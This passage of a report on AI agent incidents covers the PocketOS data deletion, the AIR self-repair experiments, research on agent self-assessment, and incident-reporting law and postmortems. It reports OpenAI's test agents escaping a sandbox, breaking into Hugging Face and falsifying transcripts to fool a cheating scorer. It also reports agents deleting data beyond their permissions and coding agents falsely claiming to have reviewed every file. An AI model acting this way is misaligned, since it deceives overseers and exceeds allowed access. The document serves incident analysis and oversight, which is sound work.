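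In the PocketOS case, several companies could have prevented the harm. PocketOS stored a powerful token where an agent could find it, Railway's API deleted the data immediately, and Cursor's safeguards did not stop the command. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which puts more of the responsibility on PocketOS.

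The rental companies had no part in these decisions, and most of their customers had probably never heard of PocketOS. Making each of them prove which supplier was at fault would be slow and cost more than many of the claims are worth. It would be more practical for PocketOS to compensate the rental companies first and then recover what it could from its suppliers. But a small business like PocketOS may not have the money to do that after an outage, so the people harmed could still go unpaid unless it has insurance or a supplier agrees to contribute early.

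## Letting the agent repair its own incident: the AIR experiments

PocketOS waited two days for people to restore its data. An agent could start repairing its own damage within seconds, since it is already logged in and has a record of what it just did. Xiao, Sun and Chen tested this idea in *AIR*, short for Agent Incident Response, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. (An unrelated catalogue of agent failures, which Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agent Incident Registry*, has the same abbreviation.)

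### How AIR works

AIR runs alongside the agent and steps in after each tool call, using rules that a developer writes in advance, mostly in ordinary English. Each rule has a trigger that names a tool, a check that describes a harmful situation, and a remedy for the agent to carry out.

When the agent finishes using a tool, AIR selects the rules that name that tool. The agent then inspects its surroundings and uses its latest result and part of its recent history to decide whether the harmful situation described in a rule exists. If it finds no harm, it carries on. If it finds harm, it follows the rule's remedy, first stopping the harm and then restoring a safe state. AIR then ends the original task.

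Finally, the agent writes a blocking rule describing the kind of plan that led to the incident. In later tasks, the agent's plans must pass such rules before any tool runs.

In the paper's main example, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies several system files, including one that lists the computer's user accounts, into a temporary folder. The folder is unprotected, so other people may be able to read the list.

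Under the developer's rule, whenever the agent runs Python code, it checks whether a copy of a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed there. It then writes a rule that blocks plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

Both rules have gaps. Deleting the copy does not help if someone has already read it, and the check does not cover who opened the file. The blocking rule would also stop the agent from copying a harmless list of time zones, but it might not stop it from pasting the account list straight into its report.

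The remedies can also destroy evidence. In another of the paper's examples, the agent opens a phishing email, and the remedy is for it to delete the message, which a security team would probably want to examine.

### What the experiments found

The three agents all used GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The tasks came from existing collections of risky tasks. In one household example, the agent pours coffee over a television that is on, and the remedy is to turn the television off and clean up the spill.

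Xiao, Sun and Chen wrote the rules by hand from the collections' descriptions of each risk. They used one rule for each category of coding task and two to five for each of the other categories. They left out tasks in which the agent refused or failed and so caused no incident. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The table adds up the results for all categories.

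| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The researchers then removed the remedies that a person had written before the incident and left the agent to work out its own repairs. In household tasks, the repair rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0%, and the average response time rose from 22 to 29 seconds. In browser tasks, the repair rate fell from 97.7% to 76.6%, and the average response time rose from 26 to 35 seconds.

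The browser comparison probably overstates AIR's benefit. The 97.7% matches 43 of the 44 incidents that AIR detected, while the 76.6% matches 36 of all 47 incidents. Counting the three missed incidents would lower AIR's rate to 91.5%, still well above 76.6%.

Another experiment ran the same tasks three times and kept the blocking rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in 100 coding tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in 100 household tasks, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in 50 browser tasks. The agents needed only 9 blocking rules for the coding tasks, 11 for the household tasks and 6 for the browser tasks.

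### What the headline rates hide

The paper's abstract reports success rates above 90% for detection, repair and preventing a repeat. But the researchers marked repair as not applicable in 18 of the 25 coding categories because they considered the harm irreversible. Those categories contain 445 of the 567 coding incidents, so success in them means preventing a repeat.

The category most like the PocketOS incident is the deletion of sensitive files. AIR detected all eight incidents in this category and prevented repeats, but the agent recovered no files. Staged deletion might have allowed a real repair, since the remedy could have been for the agent to cancel the deletion.

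AIR's detection rate was lowest for code that did not handle unexpected input, at 19 of 30 incidents. The researchers explain that the agent often never wrote the flawed code. If so, those tasks should not have counted as incidents, and AIR's true detection rate would be higher.

The browser results come from only 47 incidents in seven categories, with 4 to 12 in each. Account fraud had four, so one missed case would have cut detection in that category from 100% to 75%.

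Every incident also belonged to a category for which the researchers had written a rule, but real agents sometimes cause harm that nobody expected. A broad check, such as whether a live database has lost any tables, would cover many ways of causing the same damage, but a developer still has to think of the check.

The experiment on repeated incidents has a similar weakness, because the agents faced the same tasks in every round. All of those tasks were risky, so a rule that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. *AgentGuard* (2026), which also turns past failures into rules for coding agents, has a stricter design, with rules drawn from 461 recorded failures on 282 tasks and tested on 100 other tasks.

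Xiao, Sun and Chen tested whether AIR interrupts safe work. They gave the household agent 50 safe tasks that resembled risky ones, such as putting a potato, rather than a fork, in a microwave, and AIR raised no false alarms. It also raised none in 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of them, and the others may have failed before reaching a step that would have caused a false alarm.

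With no false alarms in 50 tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. For the eight completed browser tasks alone, the upper limit is about 31%. The paper reports no false-alarm test for the coding agent, whose rule against copying system files seems likely to block some legitimate work.

### The cost in time and rule-writing

The researchers measured how long each stage took after an incident. The figures are averages in seconds.

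| Agent | Agent's own work | Check | Repair | Writing a blocking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

The coding agent typically finished its repair about 17 seconds after the check began, much faster than a person could. But AIR cannot interrupt a running tool call. In the developer's account of the 48,000 deleted files, a single script did all the damage. If the agent ran that script as one tool call, AIR would have started checking only after all the files had been deleted.

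The checks also slow down safe work. Household tasks took 1.44 times as long with AIR, and browser tasks 1.40 times as long. Xiao, Sun and Chen suggest running a check only when the code contains a risky command, or using a smaller, faster model to check each step in parallel.

Writing the rules takes time too, so the researchers asked GPT-5 to write some from examples and used them uncorrected. These rules detected 84.6% of coding incidents, 96.0% of household incidents and 88.6% of browser incidents. The repair rate for browser tasks was 84.6%, but that seems to cover only detected incidents. If so, the agent repaired about 33 of all 44 browser incidents, or 75%.

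Some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow or too vague, and others required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file when no copy existed. The researchers conclude that people should check and correct such rules.

### Can an agent judge the harm it has just caused?

In AIR, the agent that caused an incident also decides whether one has occurred. Nobody appears to have published a replication, but other researchers have tested whether agents can make this judgment.

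In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how risky or correct an action was. Models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, when GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it gave a working solution a higher rating than a faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to about 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply.

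Some of the errors were much larger. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk from a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. More reasoning did not reliably help. Moving the action and its history into a new conversation largely avoids the problem.

AIR's checks may be less vulnerable to this bias because they describe something specific that the agent can inspect. Deciding whether a file is in a folder leaves less room for leniency than giving a general risk score. AIR's high detection rates fit this explanation, but they could also be high because the rules specified exactly which harm to look for. Giving the same checks to a fresh copy of the model and comparing the answers would be a useful test.

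*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) divides the work more strictly. Agents recreate real incidents, but a model from a different company, not the agent itself, reviews each reconstruction. No agent decides whether harm occurred, and the paper recommends judging that from the state of the system.

### Can it carry out the repair?

Even an imperfect ability to repair errors can help in a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model that uses invented probabilities. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. About 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step.

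Real agents repair many ordinary errors, such as typing into the wrong box. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues found that agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 66 of 201 in web tasks without help. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, but 18% of those in which they fixed only some, about the same as when they fixed none.

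Most of those errors were probably easier to reverse than a leak or a wrong payment. A faulty repair can also add to the damage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which leading models duplicated an action in 56% to 74% of cases when an earlier request was still pending or arrived again. An agent correcting a double payment could therefore issue the refund twice. Giving each request a unique number lets the receiving service ignore repeats, which reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% in the same benchmark.

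Agents also misreport their checks, which matters because AIR's remedies often end with a check. The same paper cites a study of coding agents. In 68% of runs, the agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review, and in 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the skipped files.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose a repair instead of following a written remedy. Their agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced ten plans, and a small model trained on people's preferences selected one. In one of their 50 test tasks, the agent has posted employee data in a public company chat. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, sends the file to the right people and explains the mistake.

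People preferred the selected repairs to the ordinary agent's about 67% of the time, though a preferred repair could still be incomplete. Two people comparing the same plans agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment also assumed that something else had already detected the harm.

On average, people favoured quick, narrow repairs over thorough ones. This preference may be a poor guide when the damage is hidden. OpenAI's rebuild of its package store in July 2026 was quick and narrow, and the agents got out again within two days.

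*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on a harder job, investigating ten cloud computers that attackers had broken into and planning repairs. No model found and dealt with every problem on any of the ten. The models handled problems that security alerts pointed to but struggled to find the rest. AIR's rules work rather like those alerts, so its results are little evidence of how well an agent would search for damage without such rules.

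Some remedies also depend on compensating actions, which agents may not have. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) looked at 38 systems for running agents and found that none offered them for effects outside the system.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Xiao, Sun and Chen acknowledge that AIR depends on the agent's reasoning and may become less reliable on complex tasks. They suggest, but do not test, having the agent report its confidence in each decision and repair so that AIR can send low-confidence cases to a person or a second checker.

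Evidence from coding suggests that such a system would miss many failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to review its own solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions an average 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were also overconfident, so a fresh conversation does not cure overconfidence.

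In an ordinary review, the models gave 72% of the failed solutions at least a 70% chance of success. If AIR asked a person to check only repairs rated below 70%, and agents judged repairs equally badly, that person would see 28 of every 100 failed repairs. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs, the 72% fell to 45%, so the person would see 55. AIR might do better, because checking that a file has gone is easier than reviewing a large piece of code.

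Lowering every score can correct for consistent overconfidence, but it does not change which cases look most doubtful. GPT-5.2-Codex gave a correct solution more confidence than a wrong one only about 58% of the time, little better than chance. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agents were also overconfident, but their scores were still useful for ranking cases.

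The right threshold also depends on the model. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that four models were overconfident in most of the situations it tested, while GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were usually underconfident. A threshold that works for one model may therefore fail after the model is upgraded.

Other signals could supplement the agent's confidence. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict which errors an agent would fail to fix, based on the task and up to five recent steps. Depending on the model, it identified between 59% and 75% of them. An organisation can also require approval based on an action's consequences, so that an agent may close a public link immediately but needs approval to send a refund or delete a file that investigators might need.

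## Telling victims, users, regulators and the public

When an agent gets into other people's systems, its owner cannot repair the damage alone. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July 2026 but could not replace them itself, so it had to ask Hugging Face to do so. After an incident like this, a company has to tell several groups, which need different information.

Victims need to know what to do next. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens. The car rental companies that relied on PocketOS needed to know, before Saturday's customers arrived, that their bookings were missing. Some victims do not know that anything has happened. If an agent has logged in to a stranger's account, the agent's activity log may be the only sign, and the company running the agent has to find the account's owner.

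Other operators need a technical warning. After OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory, JFrog could start fixing it for everyone else who used the software. Regulators need enough detail to compare incidents across companies and to check each company's own account. The public needs to know what happened and who was responsible in order to decide which products to trust and which rules to support.

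One announcement rarely suits victims, users, regulators and the public alike. JFrog needed the exact details of the flaw, but publishing them before a fix existed would have helped attackers.

### A first notice with incomplete facts

The first notice usually has to go out before investigators finish. It should tell recipients what to do now, when the incident happened, whether the harm is continuing, whom to contact and when to expect an update. It should also separate what the company knows from what it suspects and what it is still checking. Other operators will want to know which tools and credentials the agent used.

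In the invented incident in which an agent emailed 4,200 customer records to the wrong firm, the company might write to those customers the same afternoon:

> At 14:10 today, our AI assistant mistakenly sent another company a list with your name, address and recent orders. The list did not include passwords or card details. We have asked the company to delete it, but we do not yet know whether anyone opened it. Please be suspicious of any message that mentions your orders. We will write again by Friday.

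The notice does not explain why the agent chose the wrong firm, because customers do not need to know that to protect themselves and an early guess could be wrong. Hugging Face's early guesses about its attacker's model were wrong, but they did little harm because the company had offered them only as possibilities.

OpenAI also called its first findings "preliminary" when it announced its role on 21 July, in a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams. A week later, Reuters reported that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, according to a report listed by the AI Incident Database. A first notice should therefore not imply that the list of victims is complete.

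### Legal duties in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. *Regulating the Frontier*, AEI's October 2026 report, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with laws on "frontier" models. California and New York define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so only a few developers have to report anything under those two states' laws. The European Union has its own AI rules, and older laws on personal data apply to all kinds of companies.

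| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services. In the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The same 24-hour rule | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
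| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
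| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | Voluntary, for companies that have signed |
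| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Data protection authority | In force |
| GDPR, Article 34 | A personal-data breach likely to put people at high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected | In force |
| California data-breach law | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days from discovery | The residents affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | In force |

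New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the deadline. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A late version of the Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives developers 72 hours to notify both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

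The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act published on 24 July, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later.

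The amended *Article 113* keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which covers the incident-reporting duty in Article 73. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so Article 73 seems to have nothing to apply to until then. After that, if a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the reports will go to the AI Office. The amendment did not change the start date of the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

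A different EU proposal would amend the GDPR. It was still going through the legislative process on 1 July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### SB 53's four categories

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
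2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

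Under these definitions, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, unless the theft fits another category. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that result in harm, one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

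The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies only when an event already falls into one of the four categories of "critical safety incident" and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and could shut down a hospital's equipment tomorrow. If nobody has been hurt yet, the rule would apply only if the model had used deception, although other laws might still require a warning.

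The report can be short. It includes the date of the incident, why it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

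### Did the OpenAI incident qualify?

On the facts now public, the breach of Hugging Face clearly falls outside three of the categories. Nobody is known to have been hurt, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The agents did carry out an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, but no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

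That leaves deception. The law requires every part of the definition to be true at once, and each part is open to argument.

| Part of the definition | Evidence that it applies | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts and tried to make cheating look legitimate | METR thinks they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people |
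| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating | A scorer may count as a measuring tool. Breaking through a network barrier is not in itself deception |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit it | ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, and Hugging Face was not part of the test | The agents were in an evaluation, with some safeguards turned off |
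| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents evaded control and attacked a real company without instructions to do so | The known harm was limited |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to establish, because nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises risk to some degree. But they wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's later findings make the case for deception much stronger.

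The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and METR's *Frontier AI regulations* interprets it the same way. A hacking test in which the model also happens to deceive its developer could therefore still be covered by the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

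The result therefore depends mainly on the last row. The definition requires only behaviour that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm, even if no harm on that scale occurs. Hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company seems like reasonable evidence of that risk. A developer could still argue that stealing test answers is too different from killing 50 people to demonstrate it, and no court appears to have settled the point.

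California's emergency office disagreed that a report was due. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke about two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report. In a statement to Mission Local in September, the office defended the law's limited scope and gave no sign that the new evidence had changed its view.

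New York's original bill would have been more likely to cover the incident. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), that version included events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. The final version uses California's categories instead.

The case for a report is stronger under the European code, which OpenAI has signed and which lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable. If OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, the five-day reporting deadline passed on 25 July. But the AI Act does not cover models used only for research before they reach the market, and the unreleased research model did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but only a small minority of the agents used it.

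### What the authorities learned

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. It is unclear from this statement which authorities the company told, when, or in how much detail. No report under SB 53 is publicly known, but one could exist, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests and Cal OES, California's emergency services office, accepts them confidentially. From January 2027, the office must give legislators an annual summary of the reports that does not name companies.

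A report on the state's form would have added little to what OpenAI announced on 21 July, two weeks before SB 53's deadline. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the form does not cover, including how long detection took, whether there had been similar incidents before, and what safeguards the company would add before restarting its tests. The question about earlier incidents would have been especially useful, because a full answer would have included the message board that staff saw in May and the alert of 27 June.

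A shorter deadline would not have revealed those warning signs either, because the reporting period starts only when a developer discovers a reportable incident. New York's wording is somewhat stricter, since the period can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, even without a formal decision. But OpenAI's earlier warning signs were near misses or minor harms, which none of the state laws requires developers to report unless they meet the test for deception.

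California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation, which could uncover details that the form leaves out. OpenAI now wants SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), though it had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

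### When an ordinary company loses a database

Most companies that use agents do not train frontier models, so they have no reporting duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The model's developer would not have to report a deletion like the one at PocketOS either, because nobody was injured and the agent was not deceiving its developer. Car rental software is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

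Data protection law is more likely to apply. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental destruction or loss of personal data, so a deletion can count even if nobody outside saw the data. The company then has to judge the risk to the people whose data was affected to decide whom to notify. If it restores a customer table from a backup within ten minutes and nobody is affected, it must record the breach internally but probably does not have to notify anyone. If a clinic loses its patients' allergy records for two days, it should notify the authority and probably the patients as well.

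Suppose a booking company like PocketOS served car rental firms in Germany and lost their data. Because it held the data on the firms' behalf, it would have to tell them without undue delay under the GDPR. Each firm would then have 72 hours from learning of the loss to notify its data protection authority, unless risk to its customers was unlikely. A two-day outage could end before that deadline, but a firm could not simply wait to see whether the data came back. The firm could send an incomplete notice and add information later.

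California's data-breach law applies when an unauthorised person acquires data, so it would not cover the same deletion. If the agent had emailed customers' names and driving licence numbers to a stranger, the company might have had to notify those customers within 30 days. Emailing only names, addresses and orders would probably not trigger this requirement, even though the customers would want to know.

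If a deletion involves no personal data, any duty to tell customers often comes from a contract. Companies that buy software run by agents can ask for a clause requiring notice within a few hours of a serious outage or data loss, whatever the cause.

### How early to disclose

Early notice gives others time to act. If Railway had responded to the volume loss of 13 April by prominently warning all its customers about immediate deletion, PocketOS might have kept a backup elsewhere. Early notice can also build trust, since customers who hear about a problem from the press may wonder what else the company has kept quiet. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

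Early information is often wrong, though. Cloudflare's engineers, for example, at first wrongly suspected an attack. A company that sends an alarming notice after every odd log entry will teach its customers to ignore its notices. Writing and checking a notice also takes time from responders who may still be trying to stop the agent. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require a simple notice first and a full report after the incident.

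Publishing details can also help attackers, most clearly when the details describe an unpatched flaw. Even a short announcement may alert an intruder that the defenders have noticed. This is a good reason to delay publishing technical details and to tell the software's maker privately first. It is a weaker reason to delay warning victims, because asking them to change a password reveals little about how the attacker got in.

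Liability is harder to deal with because a frank notice can become evidence in a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. KQED similarly notes that if an AI developer has disclosed no escapes from testing, that does not show that none happened. Mandatory reporting reduces the disadvantage of disclosing because competitors have to report too.

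Confidential reports to a regulator also reduce the risk, but they help victims only if someone passes the warning on. SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A similar exemption for early warnings to victims would remove one excuse for waiting until every fact is certain.

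### Alerts between companies and governments

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents with one another but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence matters because its models have also hacked real systems during testing.

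In the July incident, such an alert could have included the name of OpenAI's package server. If Hugging Face had found that name by 16 July and sent it privately to the main AI developers, OpenAI could have recognised it before the agents took over more of its machines on 19 July.

An agent's mistake can look like an attack by another state, which gives governments an additional reason to share alerts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

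After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government could use the channel to explain that the intrusion was an accident and share the addresses and credentials the agents were using. China could check those details against the hospital's logs, which would be more convincing than an assurance alone. But the US government could do this only if the company had told it about the intrusion, and California's SB 53 would not necessarily require the company to report the intrusion even to the state.

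## Learning from incidents: postmortems, shared records and outside investigators

OpenAI's first repair of its package store in July 2026 failed because it fixed one flaw but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for flaws. To avoid a repeat, an organisation has to find the right causes, change them, and check that the change worked.

### The blameless postmortem

Software teams usually write postmortems without assigning blame. The writers assume that the people involved made sensible decisions given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. Teams do this mostly because an engineer who expects to lose their job over a wrong command may leave it out of the account.

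A typical postmortem starts with a timeline and then lists contributing causes, since serious failures rarely have only one. Each corrective action gets an owner and a due date, because otherwise it tends to be put off in favor of newer work.

The timeline would be short for the invented incident in which an agent emailed 4,200 customer records to the wrong firm. The manager made her request at 14:08, and the agent sent the email at 14:10. At 14:35 she noticed the address, and six minutes later staff cut off the agent's access to her mailbox. The rest of the postmortem might look like this:

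| Contributing cause | Corrective action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could email customer data outside the company without approval | Require a person to approve such emails | Security lead | 2 days |
| A recent update told the agent to finish tasks without asking questions | Tell it to ask when more than one recipient fits | Product manager | 1 week |
| The address book passed on only the first match | Pass on every match | Software lead | 3 weeks |

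Blaming the agent is no more useful than blaming an engineer, because "the model made a mistake" does not identify what to change. Agents often produce an apology and an explanation after an incident, as PocketOS's agent did in what the company's founder called a written confession. Such an explanation is more model output and may not match what caused the mistake.

Teams can learn from near misses in the same way. METR (2026), which investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face breach, described two outside attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR treated both attacks as near misses and increased its spending on security. The first attack cost it money, and many organisations would have called it an incident.

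### When training, permissions and instructions combine

A company that uses an agent can change the agent's instructions and permissions, but usually only the developer can retrain the model. The company may therefore need the developer to carry out some of the corrective actions in its postmortem. The developer, in turn, may not know what instructions and permissions the company gave the agent.

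Some causes also do harm only in combination. In the Harlow incident, investigators could test three possible causes: the manager's vague request, the instruction not to ask questions, and the address book that returned one match. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Suppose they run each combination 100 times, and the agent picks the wrong firm 40 times when all three causes are present but never when any is missing. Fixing any one of the three would then prevent this mistake. The company might still fix all of them, since the next vague request could involve a different tool.

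The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a similar method to study why agents take unapproved actions. Its researchers built test environments in which they could vary 12 factors independently, tested several models under many combinations of them, and estimated how much each factor affected the rate of unapproved actions. They chose six of the factors to test long-standing theories about why AI systems become misaligned. Twelve factors with just two settings each would give 4,096 combinations, so a company investigating one incident would have to start with a few likely causes.

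### Choosing a corrective action and testing it

Corrective actions differ in what they change, so they need different tests.

| Action | What it changes | Test for recurrence | How the fault could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | The text the model reads before a task | Many runs of the original task and close variations | The model ignores or misreads the instruction |
| Blocking rule | The plans or tool calls that the surrounding software accepts | The original action, other ways of doing the same thing, and safe tasks that should pass | The agent takes a route that the rule does not cover |
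| Narrower permissions | What any model using the credential can reach | Direct attempts at the forbidden action with the agent's credential | The agent finds another credential, or someone widens the permissions |
| Retraining | The model's general tendencies | Many runs of tasks that the developer kept out of training | The model behaves well only on tasks like those in training, or hides the fault |
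| Removal of the model | Which model does the work | A search for remaining copies, then the original task with the replacement | Someone uses a forgotten copy, or the replacement has the same fault |

Adding an instruction is the easiest change to make and usually the least effective. Jason Lemkin and the developer who reported losing 48,000 files had both already given their agents instructions that should have prevented the losses.

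Narrower permissions are easier to test because ordinary software enforces them. If the database rejects a delete command from the agent's credential, it will reject the same command again, regardless of the model's reasoning. Testers still have to try every route to the data, including other credentials the agent could find. Permissions also cannot prevent harm from actions the agent must be allowed to take, such as emailing customers.

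Retraining could fix a fault across many tasks, but it is the hardest change to verify. A model might do well on the retraining tasks only because it has learned those particular tasks. Testers should judge a model by its actions as well as its written reasoning, since it can learn to stop writing about cheating while continuing to cheat.

### How many clean runs are enough?

After a fix, a team will often repeat the failed task once, see it succeed, and close the case. For a fault that appears only occasionally, this proves very little. If the fault appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then

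chance of *n* clean runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

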